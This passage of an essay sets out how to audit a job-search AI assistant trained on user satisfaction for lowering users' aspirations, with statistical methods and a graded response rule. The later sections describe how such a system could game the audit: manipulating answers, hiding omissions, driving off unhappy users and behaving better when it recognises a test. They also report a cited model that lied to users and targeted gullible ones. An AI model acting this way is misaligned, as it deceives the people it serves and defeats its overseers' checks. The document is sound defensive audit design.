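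**A hidden common cause.** Suppose half the comparison arm is in debt. People in debt call €2,900 sufficient because of their repayments, and they rate their work situation 6.1. The others call €2,100 sufficient and rate theirs 7.1. The averages are €2,500 and 6.6, as in the case above. An auditor who doesn't know about the debts will estimate a slope of 1 / ln(2,900 / 2,100), or 3.1, and credit the lower standard with about 0.4 points. But if the debts caused both differences, persuading people to call a smaller amount sufficient would add nothing to their satisfaction, and the true share would be zero.

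The slope may also look too shallow, and so understate the effect of lower standards, if confident people both want more and are more satisfied.

A change after sign-up can both make people happier and lower the pay they call sufficient. Suppose the trained assistant finds people jobs closer to home. They are happier because they spend an hour less commuting each day, and they call less pay sufficient because they spend less on fuel. The lower figure would then be a by-product of a real improvement. Matching people on their sign-up answers can't remove this problem, because their commutes changed later. The auditor should therefore ask about commutes before reporting any share.

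### Checking how fragile the share is

Nobody can verify the second condition, so Imai and colleagues ask how badly it would have to fail to overturn a result. Their example is a 1997 experiment in which 136 students watched a news report that presented a Ku Klux Klan rally either as a matter of free speech or as a threat to public order. The public-order version lowered tolerance of the Klan by 0.54 points on a seven-point scale, though this estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. If both conditions hold, 0.51 points of that drop came through students' concern for public order. But conservative students might both care more about order and sympathize more with the Klan.

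In an analysis by Imai and colleagues, much of the indirect effect's apparent robustness came from assuming that the relationships were straight lines. They first kept that assumption, let the unexplained parts of the mediator and the outcome correlate, and recalculated the effect for each possible correlation. Its direction stayed the same unless the correlation was below −0.68. They then dropped the assumption and sorted answers into high and low. A difference of about two percentage points in the hidden makeup of the two groups was enough to put the direction in doubt.

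Ohnishi and Li (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis for causal mediation*, propose a way to turn assumptions about a hidden cause into a range. In each arm, the largest error it could produce is:

*s* × √(*k* × (*g* − 1))

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the outcome that remains after accounting for what the auditor has measured. The analyst chooses *k*, the largest share of the remaining variation that the hidden cause could explain, and *g*, which limits how closely the hidden cause can follow the mediator. If *g* is 1.1, any given level of debt can be at most 1.1 times as common among people who call €2,900 sufficient as among similar people in the same arm.

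Suppose *s* is 1.6 and the auditor has estimated an indirect effect of 0.38 points. If *k* is 0.1 and *g* is 1.1, the error is at most 0.16 points in each arm, or 0.32 in total, so the effect lies between 0.06 and 0.70. If *k* is 0.2, the range is −0.07 to 0.84, which includes zero. These assumptions are mild, since *g* would be 2 in the debt example. Ohnishi and Li recommend giving the full range before any average that depends on which values the analyst thinks are likely. For the job assistant, the auditor should report the full range first instead of announcing that three-quarters of the gain is false.

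An experiment would be better evidence. The auditor can't ethically lower people's hopes at random, but can try to restore them. A random 1,000 of the trained assistant's users could receive the true pay figures a few weeks before the survey. If the pay they call sufficient returns to €2,500 and their satisfaction drops by about 0.4 points compared with the other 1,000, the slope of 3 looks plausible. This test could reliably detect a drop of 0.21 points, but not 0.05. It would also exaggerate the effect if people were annoyed to learn that the assistant had misled them.

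### If €2,500 was never attainable

Now suppose employers in the area advertise jobs at €2,500 but give them only to people with ten years' experience, which none of these job seekers has. Every figure in the results table stays the same, and so does the estimate of 0.38 points. But the assistant's remark that almost nobody with their background earns €2,500 is now true.

| Question | If a fifth of those who try reach €2,500 | If nobody reaches it |
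|---|---|---|
| Was the information accurate and complete? | No | Yes, if there was no other route to better pay |
| Was the better option really out of reach? | No | Yes |
| Did the system gain in score? | Probably | Probably |
| Would people endorse the influence once told of it? | Most probably wouldn't | Most probably would |

The most likely explanation is now that the trained assistant accurately corrected its users' expectations. The 30% of the comparison arm who applied for better-paid jobs were wasting their time, and the assistant saved some of its users from doing the same. Their higher satisfaction may be relief at giving up a hopeless search. The service can fairly claim credit for that relief, but not for finding them better work.

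The auditor still has to check whether the assistant lowered standards by more than the facts justify. The €2,200 figure is less than the users already earn, but that isn't enough to show it, because Swiss households on average also called less than their own income sufficient. A fairer test is to tell 500 randomly chosen people in the comparison arm the true pay figures and ask them the question again. If they also settle near €2,200, the assistant has had the same effect as accurate information. If they settle near €2,400, accurate information doesn't explain the other €200. At the assumed slope, that €200 would correspond to 3 × ln(2,400 / 2,200), or 0.26 points. The gap is about 8%, and with 500 people in each group, the auditor would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 7%.

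How people act after lowering their expectations is also evidence. Bandiera and colleagues describe an Ethiopian study by Abebe and others in which optimistic job seekers lowered their expectations after attending job fairs, then searched harder and found better work. They suggest that these job seekers interpreted the fairs as information about the whole job market, whereas the Ugandan trainees interpreted missing call backs as information about themselves. If the job assistant's users stop applying for impossible jobs but apply more for possible ones, such as permanent posts at €2,400, the correction has probably helped them. If they stop applying altogether, it may have discouraged them even though it was accurate.

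### False alarms from many measures

An audit with 12 measures and 6 subgroups involves 72 comparisons. If the assistant is harmless and each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the auditor should expect three or four false alarms.

The auditor should therefore name one main measure in advance. For the job assistant, this could be the pay people call sufficient, which the trial can measure precisely and which is close to what the audit is about. The other measures help explain a difference in the main one. If the panel of job seekers insists on ten main measures, the auditor can require stronger evidence from each by lowering its false-alarm risk from 5% to 0.5%. Keeping an 80% chance of detection would then take about 70% more people.

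A single measure can mislead if suppression is rare. Suppose 10 of 100 audited satisfaction-trained assistants suppress aspirations. A measure that catches 80% of them and has a 5% false-alarm rate would flag, on average, 8 of those 10 and 4.5 of the other 90, so more than a third of the alarms would be false. Requiring a second, independent and equally accurate sign would reduce the expected number of false alarms to about 0.2, but would also reduce the expected number of correct detections to 6.4. These figures are only an illustration, because nobody knows how common suppression is.

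Signs from the same interview aren't independent, because a low mood may lead someone to name lower pay, predict less for themselves and report fewer goals. The second sign should therefore come from a different source, such as applications or the coded conversations.

### Harm that the average hides

Suppose the assistant lowers by 30% the pay that 100 foreign-trained technicians call sufficient and does not affect the other 1,900 users. The average across all 2,000 users falls by less than 2%, which the audit will probably miss. If the auditor compares those 100 technicians with the 100 similar people in the comparison arm, the effect is about six times its standard error, so the audit will almost certainly detect it. A subgroup analysis can therefore detect harm to a small group that the full trial might miss.

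The comparison is much less likely to detect mild harm. With 100 people in each group, the margin of error is about 12%, so a 5% fall would normally go unnoticed. A report that found no significant effect among technicians should give that margin, or readers may conclude that technicians are safe.

The auditor should choose a handful of subgroups before the trial, using only facts from sign-up. A group such as "people who took care-home jobs" doesn't work because the assistant may have influenced who took those jobs, so the lottery no longer makes the two arms comparable within that group. Sensible choices are people with foreign diplomas, long unemployment or low savings. The experiments by Williams and colleagues suggest adding people who follow advice without checking it, because the model learned to target users whose descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the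 chatbot. An interviewer could ask job seekers at sign-up how often they do this, and keep the answers from the developers.

An effect that is significant in one subgroup but not in another doesn't show that the assistant treats the two differently. Suppose the pay called sufficient falls by 8% among women, with a range of 3% to 13%, and by 4% among men, with a range that includes zero. The effect is significant only for women, but the gap between the two effects is 4 percentage points, with a margin of about 7, so it could easily be chance.

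The auditor may not know in advance whom the assistant discourages. They can search for badly affected groups in a random half of the data, then test only the worst affected in the other half. They can also count large falls in aspiration without identifying who had them. Suppose 9% of the trained assistant's users now want at least 30% less pay than at sign-up, compared with 5% of the comparison arm. The difference is 4 percentage points, with a margin of error of 1.6. Random error should produce about as many large falls in both groups, so the training has probably discouraged some people badly, even if the averages match because others have raised their hopes.

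### Missing answers

Combining measures makes missing answers a bigger problem. If each of six measures is missing for a tenth of participants, independently of the others, only 53% have a complete record. An auditor who analyzed only those participants would discard nearly half the trial and keep the most cooperative people. It is better to use everyone available for each measure, then work out how different the missing people's answers would have to be to overturn the result.

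Suppose 10% of the trained assistant's users didn't answer, and the people missing from the comparison arm resemble the rest of that arm. The satisfaction gap would disappear if the missing users' ratings would have averaged 2.1, which is unlikely but possible if they left in anger. The gap in the pay users call sufficient would disappear only if the missing users would have named an average of €5,200, more than twice what they earn. The finding about aspirations is therefore much safer than the finding about satisfaction.

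### A graded rule

The rule below links evidence to action in four grades, so that a single odd result doesn't shut down a useful assistant and a service can't ignore a warning just because proof is incomplete.

| Grade | Evidence required | What the service does | Cost if this is too severe | Cost if this is too lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No finding | The audit rules out a 5% fall in the main measure, and no planned subgroup shows a clear fall | Keeps the reward and repeats the audit in a year | None | The assistant goes on lowering people's hopes for another year |
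| Further inquiry | One sign, such as lower aspirations, a rise in satisfaction that conditions don't explain, or more discouraging messages | Gives the auditor more access, while the assistant keeps running | Staff time and some delay | A few more months of bad advice |
| Probable suppression | Lower aspirations, no better conditions or options, and a second sign from a different source | Corrects the messages, accepts no new users and stops further training on ratings | New job seekers miss a helpful assistant | Existing users continue with a system that may harm them |
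| Suppression | All of the above, records showing that people gave up options within reach, and advice that fails the four questions and is more common after satisfaction training | Suspends the reward, returns to the ordinary version and tells users what they missed | Users lose real help, and developers learn to distrust audits | People lose jobs or training they could have had, and the next version learns the same advice |

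An auditor should report "no finding" only when the result is precise. If the range for the main measure runs from a 15% fall to a 5% rise, the auditor has learned very little and should collect more data. The same rule applies to each planned subgroup, but the evidence must be stronger because the auditor is making several comparisons. If only the technicians are affected, the service can move them to the ordinary version the same day. It should still suspend the reward for everyone, because training on it led the assistant to single out the technicians.

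The grades don't depend on the share of the gain that came from lower standards, because that share relies on a condition nobody can check, whereas the lottery directly supports the differences in aspirations and applications. The rule also doesn't require a significant rise in satisfaction, because the trial may be too small to detect one. If the ratings are unclear, the auditor can test whether the reward favors the suspect advice.

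How certain the service should be before suspending the reward depends on which mistake is worse. If missing a case of suppression is *L* times as bad as a wrongful suspension, the service should suspend once the probability of suppression exceeds 1 / (1 + *L*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a missed case is three times as bad, the threshold is 25%, and the service should suspend at "probable suppression" without waiting for the last grade. If a wrongful suspension is four times as bad, the threshold is 80%. The service can reverse a suspension within weeks, whereas Nadia, the laboratory technician, may never get back the years she spent in the wrong job, which is a reason to set a low threshold. But job seekers bear the harm, so the panel should choose *L* before anyone sees the results.

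In the first version of the case, the finding on the job assistant reaches the highest grade if the satisfaction-trained assistant makes the false remark about pay more often than the ordinary one. Without records of what similar people earned, the same survey results would support only "probable suppression". If €2,500 was never attainable, the lower aspirations still justify further inquiry, which the auditor can close once people in the comparison arm who hear the same facts lower their standards about as much.

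## How a system could game the audit, and what limits it

If an audit finds suppression, the employment service loses a popular assistant and the developers have to retrain it, so both have a reason to want good audit results. They can get them by improving the assistant, or by changing what the auditor measures while users go on losing their aspirations. Training can also produce the second outcome unintentionally.

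### Goodhart's law

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it for control. For example, people who aim for better jobs usually name higher pay when an interviewer asks what they want. If developers train an assistant to make users name higher pay, users' answers may stop showing what they aim for.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways in which this happens. Suppose the service judges assistants by the pay their users say they want:

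- **Regressional:** Every measure contains noise, so picking the assistant with the best result partly means picking the luckiest one.
- **Extremal:** The link between measure and goal may hold only in the usual range. Someone who says €2,600 probably aims higher than someone who says €2,400, but someone who says €10,000 may be daydreaming.
- **Causal:** An intervention can move the measure without moving the goal. Telling users to "think big" before the interview may raise their answers but not their efforts.
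- **Adversarial:** Someone with different aims exploits the measure, often by one of the other three means.

An incentive can create adversaries who exploit it. Manheim and Garrabrant recount a story, which they treat as possibly legendary, about a reward the British offered for dead cobras in colonial India. In the story, people bred cobras to collect the reward, and India ended up with more cobras than before.

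In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimizing the measure further does not help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that which form applies depends on how often the measure differs from the goal by a very large amount. If such large errors are common enough, they account for most of the highest scores, and pursuing those scores can harm the goal.

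### Manipulation by the operator

In *Happiness and public choice*, Frey and Stutzer (2010) argue that adopting happiness indicators as government goals creates an incentive to manipulate them. They note that governments have lowered official unemployment by no longer counting the long-term unemployed as part of the workforce, and that several European countries used accounting tricks to get under the deficit limit of 3% of GDP for joining the monetary union. Respondents also have an incentive to misreport how they feel if they know that their answers influence policy.

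Frey and Gallus (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Policy*, describe how a government could raise a national happiness index without making anyone happier. It could leave prisoners out of the survey, send reminders only to people who are likely to be happy, drop very unhappy answers as insincere, or switch to a more flattering index. They argue that happiness is easier to manipulate than debt because nobody can check the answers against an observable truth. Their examples of actual manipulation come from debt, deficit, unemployment and inflation figures, so their case about incentives is strong, but they don't measure how often governments distort happiness surveys.

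The employment service could do all of this. It could exclude anyone who used the assistant for less than a month, or replace "How satisfied are you with your work situation?" with "How satisfied are you with the assistant?" These choices leave traces in emails, exclusion lists and changes to the survey plan. An auditor who deposited the plan before the trial can compare it with what the service did.

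Frey and Stutzer also imagine a government that makes people humble by first reducing their material aspirations, so that they appreciate later material benefits more. They point out that the goal of maximizing happiness is not enough to decide whether to accept such a policy. They would leave the decision to constitutional rules, which people agree on before they know how the rules will affect them. Similarly, the audit's panel of job seekers sets the criteria before anyone knows whose aspirations will fall.

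### Behavior that training selects

Training on satisfaction alone doesn't favor an assistant that gets users to name high pay. If the developers also reward high answers, or discard every version of the assistant that lowers them, training favors anything that keeps the answers high, including methods the developers didn't think of.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes adversarial Goodhart as a model actively manipulating the measure it is trained on. The paper describes this as unlikely in its own models, which were too weak, but entirely plausible in later ones. Two years later, Williams and colleagues trained a small model that lied to simulated users to get better ratings.

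The auditor can check whether a behavior comes from the staff's written instructions or from training by comparing the trained assistant with the ordinary version, which runs on the same instructions. If both versions tell users to think big, the instructions are the likely cause. If only the trained version does, training probably taught it to. The harm to users is the same in both cases, but the service then knows whether to change the instructions or the reward.

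### High answers without applications

Suppose that after the first audit, the developers reward the assistant when users give higher answers to the question about sufficient pay. The retrained assistant starts asking users what they are worth and praises them for naming higher figures. The auditor then repeats the trial with 4,000 new job seekers.

| | First trained version | Retrained version | Comparison arm, both trials |
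|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly pay called sufficient | €2,200 | €2,490 | €2,500 |
| Applied for a better-paid job | 18% | 19% | 30% |

The gap in answers has almost disappeared, but the gap in applications has shrunk only from 12 percentage points to 11, with a 95% range of 8 to 14. If answers and applications were still linked as they were in the first trial, a €10 gap in pay would go with 8 fewer applicants among 2,000 users. The actual shortfall is 220, so users have learned to name a figure that they don't act on.

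The retrained assistant may instead have convinced people that they would fail, so the auditor should ask users how likely they think they are to reach €2,500 within a year if they keep trying. In the first version of the invented case, 20% of similar people who kept trying succeeded. If users estimate their chance at 5%, they may still want the money but wrongly believe they are unlikely to get it. If they estimate it at 20%, a false belief doesn't explain why they aren't trying, and their high answers probably don't reflect a real desire for it.

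If sufficient pay were still the only main measure, the system would pass the second audit, because the result rules out a 5% fall. The auditor should therefore name applications as another main measure before the second trial. With 2,000 people in each arm, the trial can detect a difference of about four percentage points. Developers might then reward applications, and users might send some they don't mean. Attended interviews are harder to fake, but the auditor would have fewer of them to count.

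### Other ways to keep answers high

If the auditor always interviews users six months after they sign up, encouragement in the week before the interview will affect their answers more than encouragement in the second month. Suppose a week of encouragement adds €200 to the pay that users say they want, and the effect fades by 38% a month, the rate in Galiani and colleagues' model of housing aspirations. After two months, €77 would remain. The auditor can interview a random half of each arm at the usual time and the other half two months later. The pay that the trained assistant's users say they want would be €123 lower in the later interviews, and the auditor could measure that drop to within about €45 after subtracting any change in the comparison arm. The message logs should also show encouragement concentrated just before the interviews.

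An assistant can also leave people's ideals alone but lower their beliefs about what is attainable. It might tell Nadia, the laboratory technician, never to give up her dream, and then add that laboratories hardly ever hire people with her diploma. She still names laboratory work as her ideal but stops looking for it. The auditor can catch this by asking separately what people's ideal is and whether they think it is worth trying for. Suppose 80% of people in each arm name a better job as their ideal, but only 35% of the trained assistant's users think it is worth trying for, compared with 60% of the comparison arm. An auditor who asked only about ideals would miss that difference.

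The assistant could also game the audit by steering people toward goals it can easily meet. For example, it's easier to help Nadia finish her résumé or find work ten minutes from home than to find her a laboratory post. If the assistant persuades her that these easier goals are what she wants, she will report high aspirations and steady progress. Kanwal and Tran review research showing that people often value an option more after choosing it and value the rejected options less, mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. Job seekers who don't know what they want are therefore the easiest to steer.

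Steering like this should make users' goals more alike. If 45% of the trained assistant's users name one of the same five goals and 25% of the comparison arm do, the auditor should check whether the assistant suggested those goals. The auditor should also measure progress toward the goals people named at sign-up. Suggesting a small goal can still be good advice for someone who hasn't worked for years, so job seekers who have never used the assistant could judge how much each goal would improve a person's position.

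### Moving the harm out of sight

The audit of the job assistant concentrates on pay, so an assistant could keep pay aspirations high while getting people to accept night shifts or unpaid overtime. *National Well-Being Indexes and Goodhart's Law* (2019) makes a related point about surveys that measure wellbeing with one question. The question may track overall wellbeing well until policymakers adopt it as a target, but it then stops being a good proxy if it weights parts of life differently than people do. If an assistant lowered aspirations that the audit doesn't measure, satisfaction would rise without any measured condition or aspiration explaining it. Open interviews about what people have stopped hoping for may show auditors where to look.

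Discouragement can also move from what the assistant says to what it leaves out. If coders mark false remarks about foreign diplomas, and the developers remove every conversation containing one from the training data, the remarks may disappear while the assistant still never mentions the free course. Filtering had a similar result for Williams and colleagues' booking assistant, because the model that judged the conversations often missed subtle steering. The researchers also tried mixing safety examples into the training data. Even at up to three-quarters of the data, these examples improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks but didn't reduce the harm much.

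A fall in marked sentences doesn't prove that the system has been repaired. If marked sentences fall from 6 to 1 per 100 replies, but only 30% of eligible users recognize the free course, compared with 50% of the comparison arm, the advice is still incomplete. Lists of options written by human advisers help auditors find the missing options, because they don't depend on finding a suspicious sentence.

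### Losing unhappy users and complaints

If developers train only on the ratings they receive, a user who leaves without rating doesn't lower the reward. Dropout alone can raise the average rating, so training may favor replies that irritate dissatisfied people until they stop using the assistant.

Comparing everyone by assigned group, including those who left, protects the audit but doesn't change the assistant's reward. The developers could count a missing rating as a low one, but this would penalize the assistant for users who left because they found good jobs. Checking payroll records before filling in the missing rating could reduce this problem. The survey body should also send every nonrespondent the same number of reminders, so that the service can't remind only its satisfied users.

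A system could game complaint counts in a similar way. If the developers count each complaint against the assistant, training favors replies that prevent complaints, whether by solving problems or by warning that a complaint will delay the next payment. A fall in complaints to the service but not to an outside ombudsman would be suspicious. The auditor can also ask trained testers to pose as job seekers with an overdue payment, and count how often the assistant tells them how to complain.

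### When a system is rewarded for high aspirations

Rewarding high aspirations directly may seem an obvious remedy for suppression, but it can produce the opposite failure. Suppose developers use this reward:

reward = satisfaction + *w* × ln(pay the user calls sufficient)

Here *w* is the weight they give to aspirations. In Stutzer's Swiss data, a one-unit rise in the logarithm of sufficient income is associated with 0.384 points less satisfaction. If that link were causal and pay stayed the same, raising the logarithm by one unit would change the reward by *w* − 0.384. The assistant would still gain from lowering aspirations if *w* were 0.2, but if *w* were 0.6 it would gain from raising them, even though users earned no more.

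Only a weight of exactly 0.384 would remove both incentives, and no single weight suits everyone. Frey and Stutzer (2008), in *The Thirst for Happiness*, report that the balance between the effects of income and aspirations is similar in eastern Germany, but the effect of aspirations is relatively smaller in western Germany.

In an experiment in India, described in *How do Digital Platforms affect Employment and Job Search?*, Kelley, Ksoll and Magruder (2023) added a random subset of vocational training graduates to a digital job platform and sent some of them many text messages about vacancies. Graduates on the platform raised the lowest wage they would accept and worked significantly less. When good offers failed to appear, some lowered their expectations and went back to work. An auditor who measured only this wage might have praised the platform early on, then mistaken the later correction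 for suppression.

Raising hopes can also do longer-lasting damage. In *Aspirations and financial decisions*, McKenzie, Mohpal and Yang (2022) tested the effect of raising financial aspirations among poor entrepreneurs in the Philippines. The study included 2,593 microcredit clients, according to J-PAL's *Increasing Financial Aspirations to Improve Financial Decision-Making and Outcomes in the Philippines*. People whose aspirations were raised set more ambitious savings goals, but nearly all of them fell far short. Two years later, they had saved no more than the others, were borrowing less, were investing less in their businesses, and felt they had less control over their lives. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that aspirations set too high can lead to frustration.

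A rise in aspirations isn't inflation if the facts support it. Nadia, for example, should aim higher once she hears about the course. The warning signs of inflation are predictions well above what similar people achieve, together with refused offers and lower employment. The developers should leave aspirations out of the reward, and the auditor should check for both suppressed and inflated aspirations.

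### Defenses and their costs

Five defenses make gaming harder, but each has a price.

| Defense | What it makes harder | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out measures | Training the assistant on the audit's answers | Developers can't use some of the best evidence to improve it |
| Rotating questions | Preparing users for one question, or moving harm to a topic nobody measures | Fewer answers to each question, and weaker comparisons over time |
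| Surveys by an independent body | Selective reminders and exclusions | Money, and sharing personal data with another organization |
| Unannounced timing | Raising hopes just before an interview | More missed calls, and answers from different months |
| Answers with real stakes | Claiming aspirations that people won't act on | Time and effort for job seekers and employers |

Held-out measures help most against unintended gaming, because training can't directly reward a system for changing answers that are kept out of the training data. The measures can still leak into that data. For example, a user might tell the assistant, "Someone rang today and asked what pay I'd like", and the developers might later train on that conversation. The auditor should ask the developers to remove such passages and should keep individual answers on a separate system. Even then, training can indirectly affect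 a held-out measure that correlates with one the developers reward.

Rotating topics lets the audit cover more of people's lives. But if each person answers questions on 3 of 12 topics, about 500 people in each arm answer on any one topic instead of 2,000. This doubles the smallest difference the audit can reliably detect, from about 0.09 to 0.18 standard deviations. The auditor should therefore ask everybody about pay aspirations and rotate the other topics. Rotation doesn't remove the effect of asking, though. Kanwal and Tran point out that people often form preferences while answering, so a question about night shifts may make someone mind them. Asking both arms the same questions keeps this effect equal between them, unless the assistant has changed how people react to being asked.

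An independent survey body has its own interests, such as winning the next contract. *Happiness and Public Policies* (2022) recommends that a government's happiness index compete with indices from independent groups, alongside material indicators of development. Using many indicators helps, according to Frey and Gallus, because politicians find it difficult to manipulate all of them. However, *Happiness and Public Policies* warns that such safeguards can't eliminate political distortion.

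Independence also doesn't stop users from answering strategically. Suppose a fifth of the trained assistant's users hear that the service may withdraw the assistant if people want less pay. They want to keep it, so each adds €300 to the pay they name. This raises the average by €60, enough to hide a modest fall. The interviewer should explain truthfully what the study is for, without saying which answers would count against the assistant.

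Real stakes help with this problem, because an applicant who picks a vacancy from the auditor's list may have to attend an interview. But someone in debt may choose a poorly paid job that starts tomorrow, whatever she hopes for. The auditor can still compare the arms, because random assignment should balance debts between them at the start, but can infer little about one indebted person's aspirations from her choices.

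### Tests that a model may recognize

A model that recognizes a test can behave better during the test than with real users. Scripted conversations are especially easy to recognize because testers may write more neatly than job seekers, ask unusually direct questions or never come back.

A model can also pass an audit without recognizing that it is being tested. The simulated chatbot therapist targeted only a few users, so testers who didn't resemble them would have seen only good advice. Williams and colleagues conclude that someone needs to examine the model's replies on the kind of conversations it was trained on, which usually only the developer has. The auditor should therefore get access to that data. Asking the model about its own conduct is a poor substitute. When Williams and colleagues confronted their model about treating users differently, it tended either to end the conversation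 or to "admit" to tailoring its answers.

Suppose the job assistant mentions the free course to 27 of 30 testers, but to only 80 of 200 real users who qualify for it. The auditor may not know whether the assistant recognized the testers or responded to the way they wrote. Either way, the 40% rate among real users is the one that matters. Sampling ordinary conversations after they have ended gives the assistant no scripted test to recognize. The auditor should also keep sampling after the trial, in case the assistant or the service behaves better during it.

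### When audit results enter training

Anderson and colleagues would first use answers to their delayed follow-up questions to evaluate a model, and would train on those answers only after researchers have validated them. This is a reasonable way to improve a reward, but the validation covers only answers collected before any model was trained on them. Once training begins, the auditor needs other measures to check whether the answers still mean the same thing.

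In the earlier illustration, 10 of 100 assistants suppress aspirations, and an audit catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the harmless ones. On average, 2 suppressive assistants and 85.5 harmless ones pass, so an assistant that passes has about a 2% chance of being suppressive. If developers trained on the audit's measures and the audit then caught only 30% of suppressive assistants, 7 of the 10 would pass. The chance that a passing assistant is suppressive would rise to nearly 8%, not far below the 10% that applied before any audit.

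An audit can lose value even if none of its measures is used in the reward. Suppose developers have 20 equally good versions, and each estimate of the pay users want has a standard error of €30. The version with the highest estimate will look about €56 better than average by luck alone. If the developers release that version and cite its result, they are reporting mostly noise. They should choose a version using their own data, and the auditor should then test it on new job seekers.

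The developers still need to know what to fix, so the auditor can show them that the assistant made a false claim about pay or left out a course, without giving them individual answers to the aspiration questions. After each audit, the auditor can publish the exact questions so that outsiders can check the work. Because the developers can then see those questions too, the auditor can write new held-out ones for the next trial. Some of the old questions should stay in the survey to show changes over time, but good answers to those alone shouldn't be enough to pass.
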